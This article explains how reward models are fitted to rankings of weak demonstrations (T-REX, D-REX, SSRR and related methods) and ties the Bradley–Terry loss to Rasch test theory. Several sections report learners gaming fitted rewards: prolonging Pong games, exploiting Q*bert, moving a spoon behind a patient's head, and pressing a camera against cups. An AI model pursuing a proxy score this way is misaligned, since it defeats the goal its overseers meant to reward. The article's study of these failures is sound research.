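# When rankings of weak behaviour can justify rewarding behaviour better than any observed

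## Rankings, rewards and hidden scales

Reward extrapolation is a way of training a machine to perform a task better than anyone has shown it. A person supplies several examples of the task done poorly or passably and ranks them from worst to best. A program then searches for a scoring rule that gives higher-ranked examples higher scores, and the machine learns by trial and error to score as high as it can, ideally higher than the best example. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) showed that this can work in video games and simulated robots. Developers now use closely related methods to train chatbots on human preferences.

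Using a ranking of weak performances to place performances stronger than any observed on a scale is a measurement problem. Statisticians and psychologists have built models for problems of this kind since the 1920s, and reward learning today uses the same formulas.

### Four recordings of a robot

Suppose someone uses a joystick to steer a small wheeled robot that carries cups from a sink to a shelf, and records four runs of five minutes each. Each recording is a demonstration, which is an example of behaviour, good or bad, given to a learner. It can be written as a list of situations and actions, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), which textbooks such as Santana's *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) call a trajectory.

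Suppose that every unbroken cup on the shelf is worth one point. That rule is the reward, and the total over one whole run is the return. The four recordings have returns of 2, 3, 4 and 7. In symbols, the return of a run is

J(τ | R\*) = Σₜ γᵗ R\*(sₜ)

where R\* is the true reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for a little less. The cup example ignores γ.

Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error part. The robot follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the training program shifts that policy towards actions that brought a higher return. This requires someone to write down the reward, which is easy for cups but very hard for a tidy kitchen or a helpful answer. For these, developers instead use a reward model, a function fitted to human or automatic judgements that gives any behaviour a score. Here the person ranks the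 four recordings, and a program fits a function that gives higher-ranked runs higher totals. The robot then trains against the fitted function, without access to the true reward.

### Why copying tends to stop at the demonstrator's level

The robot could copy the recordings without a ranking, using behavioural cloning. This method treats each recorded moment as an example of the action to take in that situation, and fits a policy to the whole collection. As Santana notes, the approach assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. A policy cloned from the joystick runs will carry and drop cups roughly as the person did.

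Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) stated the limit on imitation precisely in *Transcendence*. If several experts face the same situations equally often, a perfect imitator of their pooled data learns the average of their action probabilities. Its expected reward is then the average of the experts' expected rewards, so it cannot beat the best expert.

An imitator can, however, outperform its sources if it always picks its most probable action, where an exact copy would choose at random in proportion to the probabilities. In effect, it takes a majority vote among its sources. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models only on games by players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, and with this change both models played at about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass its sources, which they attribute to a lack of diversity in its data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*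 (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect skill denoising and adds two other ways to surpass the sources, skill selection and skill generalization. Copying can therefore remove mistakes that demonstrators make at random or do not share, but majority voting preserves mistakes that nearly all of them make.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the behaviour and then trains a policy on that reward, which in principle lets the learner pursue what the demonstrator was trying to do. But it usually assumes that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Brown and colleagues object that such methods look for a reward that "justifies" the demonstrations, so the learner's performance stays tied to the demonstrator's. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, attribute the problem to maximum likelihood fitting, which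 tends to give high reward to whatever the demonstrator does often. If the person with the joystick always swings wide around the table, the wide swing tends to get high reward even if it isn't part of the goal.

A ranking adds a contrast between runs. The wide swing occurs in all four runs, so it cannot explain why one ranks above another, but the number of cups on the shelf can. A ranking also excludes some useless reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits any set of unranked demonstrations, but a single pair with a clear winner rules it out.

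In a follow-up, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, put this geometrically. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as cups shelved and distance driven, with unknown weights w. If Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the feature totals of two runs, ranking the second above the first means

w · (Φ₂ − Φ₁) > 0

which cuts the space of possible weights in two and discards one side. If the cuts fell at random, seven of them would remove about 99% of the candidates. Real comparisons are not random cuts, since they all concern the behaviour that happens to be on tape, and the candidates left standing can still be wrong. Kim and colleagues construct data sets in which some blend of the demonstrators comes as close to optimal as one likes, and yet under the reward fitted to the ranking, truly optimal behaviour falls short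 of the top score by a fixed amount. A ranking gives the learner a chance of passing the demonstrator. Whether the chance is a good one depends on how the fitted scores relate to the quantity behind them, which is the problem that test theory addresses.

### Hidden scales

Nobody can observe a pupil's ability in arithmetic, only right and wrong answers. Ability is a latent trait: a quantity that one infers from answers, wins or rankings. Each question that yields evidence about it is an item. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model in 1960 that places pupils and items on one line:

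P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the pupil's ability and δ is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is one half, and it rises towards 1 along an S-shaped curve as θ increases above δ. Equivalently, the logarithm of the odds of success equals θ − δ, measured in units called logits.

The model has a property that makes it attractive for measurement. Give two pupils the same item, subtract their log-odds, and the difficulty drops out, leaving θ₁ − θ₂. The comparison comes out the same whichever item one uses. Real items are less obliging, and a common variant therefore adds a discrimination parameter a:

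P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − δ)))

A larger a makes the curve steeper. For a pupil one unit above the item's difficulty, the chance of success is 62% when a is 0.5, 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2. A steep item separates pupils near its difficulty much better than pupils far from it. Including a makes the model more realistic, but the difference between two pupils' log-odds is now a(θ₁ − θ₂), which changes from item to item.

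Now replace the item with an opponent. If i and j compete, the strength of j can play the part of the difficulty that i has to overcome, and the same curve becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(λᵢ − λⱼ)))

The opponents in the Bradley–Terry model may be chess players, essays or two answers from a chatbot. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. The paper also describes how to derive it from Rasch's model. If both competitors sit the same test and we count only the occasions on which exactly one of them passes, the difficulty of the test cancels, and the probability that competitor i was the one who passed is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula.

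If i beats j 75% of the time, the odds are 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and the gap in strength is ln 3, or about 1.10 logits. Suppose that j also beats a third competitor, k, 75% of the time. The gaps add up to 2.20 logits, the odds multiply to 9, and the model predicts that i will beat k 90% of the time, although i and k have never met. This is already a small extrapolation, because the two gaps came from win rates but adding them relies on the assumed curve. The probit, a curve of similar shape, gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit similarly in practice.

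### The loss that trains reward models

Reward models for chatbots learn from pairs. Someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for each answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard training objective in a few lines. Assume that the answers' scores are Bradley–Terry strengths. The probability of the observed choice is then σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the same S-shaped curve as before. Maximum likelihood asks for the scores that make all the observed choices as probable as possible. Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns that into a quantity to minimise:

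loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.29 if the chosen answer leads by 1.10 and rises to 1.39 if it trails by 1.10. When people choose one answer of a pair three times out of four, the average loss for that pair is lowest when that answer leads by 1.10. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the procedure as "logistic regression on reward differences". Brown and colleagues use the same loss for ranked demonstrations, but replace r with the sum of the predicted rewards along a run. Training a reward model is thus a form of test scoring that scores behaviour instead of pupils.

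The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the loss. Zhao concludes that the raw score does not measure how good an answer is. A high score means only that the answer would probably beat certain others.

### Two meanings of "better than the demonstrator"

People who claim that a learner has surpassed its demonstrator may mean either of two things. Brown and colleagues define both in their follow-up. Let π̂ be the trained policy, J(π̂ | R\*) its expected return under the true reward, and τ₁ to τₘ the demonstrations. The policy beats the average demonstration if

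J(π̂ | R\*) > (1/m) Σᵢ J(τᵢ | R\*)

and it beats the best demonstration if

J(π̂ | R\*) > maxᵢ J(τᵢ | R\*)

In the cup example the average return is 4 and the best is 7, so a robot that shelves five cups per run beats the average but falls well short of the best. Beating the average can be very easy. A robot that repeated the fourth recording every time would score 7 without any extrapolation, and adding a fifth recording in which every cup breaks would lower the average from 4 to 3.2. Reward extrapolation in the full sense means beating the best demonstration. However, the best run may be partly due to luck, and a demonstrator of constant skill will tend to produce a better one if recorded for longer. Zhang and colleagues use a standard in between, the average performance of the best expert.

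The distinction matters for reading the theory. The main theorem in the follow-up by Brown and colleagues guarantees only that the policy beats the average, and it does so when

J(π\* | R\*) − J(D | R\*) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

The left side is the room for improvement, which is the return of the optimal policy π\* minus the average return of the demonstrations D. On the right, ε_Φ measures how far the trained policy's feature totals are from those of the optimal policy, and ‖ε‖∞ is the fitted reward's largest error in any situation. Together, the two terms on the right cap how far the trained policy can fall below the optimum. Suppose the optimum is 12 cups and the cap is 6. The policy must then score at least 6, which beats the average of 4, but it isn't guaranteed to beat the best run, which scored 7. That guarantee would require a cap below 5.

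How strict this condition is depends on γ. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can reduce the return by as much as 2 points. This error is the largest across all situations, including those that no demonstration contains, so nobody can measure it from the demonstrations alone. The theorem gives a sufficient condition but no way to check whether it holds.

### The argument in premises

The case for training on a ranked set of weak examples, and expecting something better than all of them, comes down to this:

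1. The order of the demonstrations carries enough information about the distances between them.
2. Whatever made one weak demonstration better than another still makes behaviour better at higher levels.
3. The judge's ranking tracks true quality.
4. The fitted reward remains a good guide while a policy trains to maximise it.

Therefore a policy trained on the fitted reward will achieve a higher true return than the best demonstration.

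Each premise can fail on its own, as the robot example shows. For distances, suppose that a broken cup subtracts c points, an amount the person has in mind but never states. The person ranks a run with three cups shelved and none broken above a run with four shelved and two broken. The program can infer from this only that c is more than one half. The ranking is the same at c = 0.6 and c = 10, but the runs are 0.2 points apart in the first case, where the robot should hurry, and 19 points apart in the second, where it should move slowly.

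Speed illustrates the second premise. Among slow, hesitant runs, the faster ones shelve more cups, so a reward model that has learned to favour speed will reproduce the whole ranking. The cups tip over above a certain speed, but none of the recorded runs reaches it.

Whether the premise about the judge holds depends partly on what the judge can see. Someone watching from the doorway will not notice a chip on the far side of a cup. It also depends on who the judge is. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from many evaluators does not recover a neutral "human preference". The resulting score depends on which comparisons people made and on how the fitting procedure weighs their disagreements.

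The fourth premise concerns how training affects the reward model's errors. A policy trained to score highly will find behaviour that the model overrates as well as behaviour that is good. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that optimising a fixed reward learned from rankings can lead an agent into situations absent from the demonstrations. The reward may also depend on the wrong features from the start. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes reward models whose scores correlate with spurious patterns instead of with what drives human judgement. For example, if camera images of a crowded shelf coincided with high rankings, the robot can raise its score by placing its camera against the cups already there.

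## Experiments with games and simulated robots

In 2019 Brown and colleagues tested the argument with an algorithm called Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation, or T-REX. They used Atari games and simulated robots, where the software records a true score. The learner is never given that score, but the researchers can use it afterwards to check the learner's performance and its fitted reward.

### From twelve ranked games to a new player

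T-REX starts from a set of runs ranked from worst to best. It needs only the images from each run, not the actions. For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues trained a player on the true score with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They recorded twelve full games at intervals during training and ranked them by true score.

Twelve runs make only 66 pairs, very few for a network that has to learn from images. The program therefore cuts the runs into snippets. It picks two runs at random, takes 50 to 100 consecutive observations from each, and labels the snippet from the higher-ranked run as better. For most games this produced 6,000 labelled pairs. Some of the labels are wrong, since even the best recording of the cup robot contains a minute in which it drives back empty. Brown and colleagues accepted these errors to get more data. They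 also required the better run's snippet to start no earlier in the game than the worse run's, which pushes the fitted reward to rise as a game goes on.

A neural network then takes each observation s, made up of four consecutive frames, and outputs one number, r̂(s). Adding these numbers over a snippet gives its predicted return, and the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the better snippet's total above the worse one's. The data don't mark which moment made a snippet better, so training has to find features of single observations that reproduce the order when added up. Brown and colleagues blanked out the on-screen score and number of lives so that the network couldn't learn to read them.

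In the last step, a new PPO player trains for 50 million frames with r̂ in place of the game's score. For the racing game Enduro, r̂ was fitted to whole runs at a reduced frame rate, because a player trained on a reward fitted to short snippets scored no points.

### High scores and accurate rewards

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The table also shows whether the fitted reward tracked the true score on runs outside the training data, and how T-REX did when paid crowd workers ranked the runs.

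| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Predicted returns track true returns? | T-REX, crowd rankings | Crowd accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | Yes | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | Yes | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | Yes | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Less well | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | Less well | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | Less well | 66,082 | 76% |
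| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | Yes | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | Yes | 1,005 | 85% |

Each T-REX figure is an average over 30 games played by the best of three separately trained players. Choosing the best player requires the true score, which someone with only a ranking would not have, so the figures somewhat overstate how well the method would do in practice. The gap between T-REX and plain imitation is still wide. A cloning method trained on the same recordings scored below the average demonstration in every game.

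Brown and colleagues also tested extrapolation more directly, without involving the new player. They collected runs much better than any demonstration and plotted each run's predicted return under the fitted reward against its true return. In five games, the predictions kept rising with the true score well beyond the best demonstration. In Space Invaders, the observation with the highest predicted reward showed a screen cleared of aliens, which no demonstration had achieved.

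In Pong, the fitted reward favoured long games, which ended in neither a clear win nor a clear loss. The player therefore learned to prolong games rather than win them, though its score of −2 still beat the best demonstration's −6. The rule about when snippets may start could have contributed to this, since it favours whatever comes late in a game.

In Q\*bert, the predicted returns fitted poorly, yet the player scored forty times as much as the best demonstration. It had learned to earn points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations. In their follow-up, Brown and colleagues trained a Q\*bert player on a constant reward of one per time step, and it averaged about 17,000 points. A high score in this game is therefore hardly evidence that the learned reward reflects anything in the ranking.

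The simulated robots had to move forward as fast as possible. T-REX used the nine worst recordings of Hopper, a one-legged robot, to produce a policy that travelled 15.1 units. The best demonstration travelled 3.7, and a policy trained on the true reward travelled 15.9. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the best demonstration reached 12.5 and T-REX reached 46.9, but training on the true reward reached 199. HalfCheetah's weakest demonstrations showed a crawl, and T-REX learned a faster crawl. With the second and better set of demonstrations for the four-legged Ant, T-REX reached only 7.3 while the demonstrations reached 54.6, and the fitted reward correlated less well with the true one. All three robots also received a hand-written penalty for using too much force, so their training did not rely on the ranking alone.

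The demonstrations in these experiments came from a program still learning the task, which may make the direction of improvement easier to detect than in human play. Brown and colleagues therefore repeated the test with recordings of human novices, again ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It failed in Ms Pacman and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. Like Hero, these two games involve mazes and several objectives at once.

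### Wrong rankings

Brown and colleagues tested how ranking errors affect T-REX by putting the Hopper demonstrations in their true order and then randomly swapping neighbouring ones. T-REX performed reasonably well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order.

For the Atari games, they also showed pairs of videos to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with a short description of each game's goal. Six workers judged each pair, and the majority vote became the label. These labels matched the true order for 63% to 88% of pairs in seven games and 59% in Enduro. Trained on these labels, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

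Label accuracy does not explain which games failed. The method succeeded on Beam Rider with 63% label accuracy but failed on Hero with 78%, as it had with a perfect ranking. The crowd's labels turned a success into a failure only in Enduro and Pong. The experiment with random swaps is a mild test, because random errors do not push the reward in any particular direction, whereas a mistake that most judges share does.

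Brown and colleagues also ranked the robots' runs without judges, by when they occurred, assuming that a learner's later attempts are better. On most sets of demonstrations, the results were comparable to those from the true ranking. On the weakest HalfCheetah set, the policy travelled 51.4 units, slightly further than with the true ranking.

### Rankings made by adding noise

Many collections of recordings come with neither rankings nor dates. The follow-up by Brown and colleagues, which also contains the theorem on beating the average demonstration, introduced Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX) for these cases. D-REX first clones a policy from the unranked demonstrations. It then runs the clone with varying amounts of noise, replacing its action with a random one with probability ε at each step. The clone performs about as well as the average demonstration when ε is near 0 and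 acts entirely at random when ε is 1. D-REX ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, and T-REX then learns a reward function from these rankings. In the Atari experiments, D-REX used ten demonstrations to generate 100 ranked runs, twenty at each of five noise levels.

The method assumes that the demonstrator is better than random play and that performance falls as noise increases. Brown and colleagues tested the second assumption on two robots and seven Atari games, and performance fell nearly steadily in each. However, more than one reward can fit a correct ranking. Random joystick movements would make the cup robot drop cups and also move jerkily, so a reward for smooth driving would fit the ranking just as well as a reward for cups on the shelf.

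D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three training runs. The gain was 77% on Hopper and 418% on HalfCheetah. D-REX scored 95 in Breakout, compared with 59 for the best demonstration, and 801 in Seaquest, compared with 720. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

For the Atari games, both T-REX and D-REX squeeze the fitted reward into the range from 0 to 1 before training, so every extra time step brings the player some reward, and survival alone might explain the gains. The baseline for this is the constant-reward player, which receives one point per time step. It beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, three of the seven games. D-REX did better than the constant reward in every game except Pong, and the difference was clearest where a player can survive by doing nothing.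 The constant reward scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, against 248 and 801 for D-REX.

D-REX also needed extra data. Without it, the player sometimes sat at the start screen and collected small rewards indefinitely. Brown and colleagues prevented this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last.

### The curve of performance against noise

D-REX knows how much noise went into each run but uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, showed what this loses. Take three runs with increasing noise and fitted returns r₁, r₂ and r₃, and hold r₁ and r₃ fixed. The part of the loss that depends on r₂ is

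−log σ(r₁ − r₂) − log σ(r₂ − r₃)

Raising r₂ narrows the first gap and widens the second. The total loss is smallest when the gaps are equal, which puts r₂ halfway between r₁ and r₃. This result does not depend on the noise levels, so noise of 0%, 50% and 100% gives the same spacing as noise of 0%, 1% and 100%, although 1% noise may hardly matter. The proof assumes the three returns can vary independently, and a network that scores many runs through shared features has less freedom. But nothing else in the loss could correct the spacing.

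Chen and colleagues then measured the real relationship by adding noise to fully trained players in five Atari games and five robot tasks. Performance usually followed an S-shaped curve,

performance(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

where η is the share of random actions, x₀ and k set the position and steepness of the drop, and c and y₀ set its height and floor. The curve accounted for 99.6% of the variation on average, against 81.2% under D-REX's assumption. The steepness and position differed from task to task, so no single curve would serve for all of them.

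Their method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), uses the curve to supply distances. An existing inverse reinforcement learning method first extracts a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations. SSRR adds noise to the policy, estimates the return at each noise level with the rough reward, and fits the S-curve to those estimates. It then trains the final reward so that each run's total reward matches the curve's height at that run's noise level. The distances therefore depend on the rough reward and the assumed shape, and both can be wrong.

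On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, the final rewards correlated with the true reward at 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97, compared with 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 for the original D-REX. Part of the difference comes from the noisy runs, which Chen and colleagues generated in a better way. When they gave D-REX the same runs, its correlation on Hopper rose to 0.88, so the curve added little there. On Ant, its correlation fell to 0.20, and the improvement required both the new runs and the curve.

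The policies trained on these rewards scored 2.6 to 3.3 times as high as the best demonstration, and well above D-REX. For both methods, however, Chen and colleagues trained five reward models and kept the one that correlated best with the true reward, which nobody could do in a real application. They also tried SSRR on a physical robot arm, which learned a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. Three in four of its strokes succeeded, and those returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did.

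Correlations of this kind can be misleading in the standard versions of Hopper and Ant. A run ends when the robot falls over, so the true return is almost proportional to the length of the run, and any constant positive reward correlates almost perfectly with the true one. Chen and colleagues switched off the early ending before comparing methods.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay later found two further faults in using noise to produce rankings (*Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, 2021). A random action does little harm at most moments and great harm at a few, so the damage depends on chance. Noise also produces only some kinds of bad behaviour. They instead degraded the policy systematically, and the resulting rewards correlated with the true reward at least as well as SSRR's.

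### Rewards that latch on to the wrong cause

A fitted reward can rank new runs almost perfectly and still be useless for training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* on three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They fitted each reward to more than 52,000 correctly labelled pairs and tested it on pairs from other runs.

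| Task | Test pairs in the right order | Success after training on the fitted reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost every recorded run brings the spoon towards the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. A reward that rises as d falls ranks these runs in almost the same order as one that rises as the distance |d| shrinks. Once the spoon is past the mouth, however, the first reward keeps rising as the spoon moves further back, while the second falls. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

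In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. The trained arm folded up and spun at speeds that no recorded run had reached. Under the fitted reward, this behaviour scored 45 and a policy trained on the true reward scored only 3, so the fault was in the fitted reward rather than the training algorithm.

Tien and colleagues generated their comparisons by adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy, so the data included good runs as well as bad ones. The ambiguity therefore did not come from relying on weak examples, and adding more strong ones would not necessarily have helped. A reward fitted only to weak behaviour has the same ambiguity, and its training data contains no examples of success.

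Removing irrelevant measurements from the reward model's inputs steadily improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading measurement was the spoon's position, which the reward needs. When the reward model had no measurements of the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. Errors in the preference labels also damaged the policies, even though test accuracy stayed high. Some models that ordered 99.5% of validation pairs correctly led to worse behaviour than others that ordered 98.5% correctly.

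*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this failure reward confusion and relates it to a known failure in the game CoinRun. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so players trained on the true reward can learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

### Newer methods

Recent work still uses the central step of T-REX and D-REX. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) used a T-REX reward to label a large store of recorded behaviour, then trained a policy only on those recordings. Across twelve robot data sets and a 3D game, the policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, with a combined score of 1,052 against 1,026. Behavioural cloning scored 616. For Hopper, ranking as few as ten runs was enough. The rankings came from true scores, not from people. The training method penalises departures from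 the recorded actions, so these policies stay closer to their data than the original T-REX players did.

In several data sets, the fitted reward produced better policies than the true reward. Sestini and colleagues say this is because the training algorithm could predict future returns more easily under the fitted reward. In one of those data sets, just rescaling the true reward also improved the policy, so a policy's score depends partly on how easy its reward is to train on.

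In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues object for this reason to judging reward models by the policies they produce. Unstable training can produce a poor policy from a good reward, and a policy trained on a bad reward can still score well through a lucky exploit, as in Q\*bert. They propose building a chain of policies that improves step by step from the rejected behaviour to the preferred behaviour, then checking whether the reward model ranks them correctly. This avoids training a new policy for every candidate reward. But the method assumes that the preferred behaviour is already optimal, so it can't test whether the reward model extrapolates to better behaviour.

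Other recent methods widen the kinds of judgement a reward can learn from. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, present an algorithm called LEOPARD that combines pairwise preferences with ranked examples of good and bad behaviour. It treats each item in a ranking as the winner of a contest against everything below it:

P(i wins) = exp(R(i)) / (exp(R(i)) + Σₖ exp(R(k)))

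where R is the predicted return and the sum runs over the items ranked below i. With one lower item, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With limited feedback, LEOPARD outperformed the usual practice of learning from demonstrations first and preferences afterwards. However, it ranks the good demonstrations above anything the learner does, including what it will do later. That makes sense when the demonstrations come from an expert, as they did in the experiments. With mediocre demonstrations, the ranking would become false as soon as the learner overtook them.

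In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) replace comparisons with ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Their method, R4, draws one run from each rating class, ranks the runs by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between rank and rating. If runs rated 1, 2 and 0 are ranked 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. During training, R4 smooths the ranks so that small changes in the reward change the loss.

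Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors and the model can represent the true reward, the rewards with the lowest loss are exactly those that rank every higher-rated run above every lower-rated one. The true reward is one of them, but the loss does not distinguish it from the others. In a study with eight people, who chose to use between 4 and 12 rating classes, R4 led to faster learning and higher returns than an earlier rating method on both robot tasks.

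R4 can also collect ratings while the learner trains. It adds a new class when the learner's runs fall outside the range of the existing classes, and merges the lowest classes as poor runs become rare. With simulated ratings, this version reached higher final returns than four competing methods in four of six robot tasks. Raters see better behaviour as the learner produces it, so the reward has to extrapolate less. However, they have to keep rating throughout training, which T-REX does not require.

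## What an order says about distances

In the proof by Kharyal and colleagues, the true reward ties with every other reward that ranks the rated runs correctly. All rankings leave such ties, because any increasing function of the returns preserves their order. The four joystick recordings have returns of 2, 3, 4 and 7, but scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the same ranking, as do 2, 3, 4 and 400. A perfect ranking of separate items therefore doesn't determine the distances between them, however many items it contains.

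Someone who knows only which of two runs is better has ordinal information. Interval information also includes the relative sizes of the gaps, for example that the step from 4 cups to 7 is three times the step from 2 to 3. It does not fix the zero or the unit, so Celsius and Fahrenheit are equally good interval scales for temperature.

The gaps between returns matter because training aims to maximise a policy's average return, which depends on the size of those gaps. Suppose one policy shelves 7 cups half the time and 2 cups otherwise, while another always shelves 4. The erratic policy is better because it averages 4.5. If we replace the four returns with their ranks, 1 to 4, then 2, 4 and 7 cups become 1, 3 and 4. The erratic policy now averages 2.5 and the steady one 3, so the steady one looks better.

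### Options that never lose

Bradley–Terry scores have no finite best fit to a perfect ranking. Suppose A beats B in all ten comparisons. If A leads by d logits, the probability of that record is σ(d)¹⁰, which is 4% at d = 1, 94% at d = 5 and 99.95% at d = 10. The probability keeps rising as d grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe the same failure in terms of probabilities, where the estimated chance of an upset can be exactly 0.

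The mathematician L. R. Ford gave the condition for finite scores in 1957, in *Solution of a Ranking Problem from Binary Comparisons*. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) states it as a requirement that, however one divides the options into two groups, some option in the first group has beaten one in the second. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains that if the condition fails, either nobody has compared some group with the rest or that group has never won against the rest. A perfect ranking of four recordings fails the condition at each gap between neighbouring ranks. The worst recording never beats the other three, the worst two never beat the best two, and the best never loses, so all three gaps are infinite.

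*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) reports that replacing the logistic curve with the normal one does not help, and discusses two remedies. One is a prior, a belief stated in advance about how large the gaps are likely to be. The other is a small change to the table of wins that makes Ford's condition hold. The simplest change adds k imaginary wins to each side. With ten wins out of ten, the gap becomes ln((10 + k)/k), which is 2.40 for k = 1, 3.04 for k = 0.5 and 4.62 for k = 0.1. The data are the same each time, so the distance comes from the choice of k.

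Neural reward models rarely reach infinite scores, because training stops after a finite number of steps and one network has to score every run. These limits therefore help set the distances between scores, much as the D-REX loss imposed its own even spacing.

### Distances from mistakes

If B wins one of the ten comparisons, the odds against it are 9 to 1 and the gap is 2.20 logits, whereas the gap is infinite if B wins none.

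To see what upsets contribute, write the Bradley–Terry model with an extra number s for the size of the judge's random errors:

P(i beats j) = σ((λᵢ − λⱼ) / s)

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time when s = 1. A judge whose errors are half as large picks A 90% of the time, and one whose errors are a tenth as large picks A 99.998% of the time. With the most accurate judge, a data set of ordinary size would contain no upsets for this pair or for a pair twice as far apart. The data would not show which gap was larger, so the better judge provides less information about distance.

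Psychometricians, who design and analyse mental tests, call this the Rasch paradox. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, explains it using exams. If examiners could remove every source of error, each pupil would answer an item correctly exactly when their ability was at least equal to its difficulty. Those answers would give the order of pupils and items, but not the distances between them. In other sciences, better observing conditions make measurements more precise, but here they would make measurement impossible. Michell compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through haze, finds them gone when the haze clears, and concludes that the haze had produced them.

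In an earlier article, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), Michell traced all the information about distance in an item response model to the assumed distribution of errors, which is the part of the model that psychometricians know least about. One can picture a pupil's performance on an item as ability plus a random error, with a correct answer whenever the sum reaches the item's difficulty. Without the error, a correct answer shows only that ability is at least as great as difficulty, not by how much it is greater.

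Klaas Sijtsma argued in 2012 that the Rasch paradox does not exist, and Stephen Humphry replied that it can arise if a test is precise enough. Sijtsma and Emons (2013), in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, answered that the debate fails to separate formal models, ideas about how people respond to items, and the data they produce. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, maintained that the paradox is real. *Measurement and Mind* illustrates the paradox with simulated data and concludes that Rasch scores indicate only an order in the trait itself.

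Upset rates give distances in units of the judge's error, but the size of that error may change from pair to pair. Suppose readers choose an essay over a copy of it with one misspelt word 99% of the time, and over a different essay 75% of the time. The fitted gaps are 4.60 and 1.10 logits, so one misspelling counts for about four times as much as all the differences between the two essays. Readers make few mistakes about the misspelling because the two versions are easy to compare, even though they hardly differ in quality.

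### Noisy and perfect comparisons of runs

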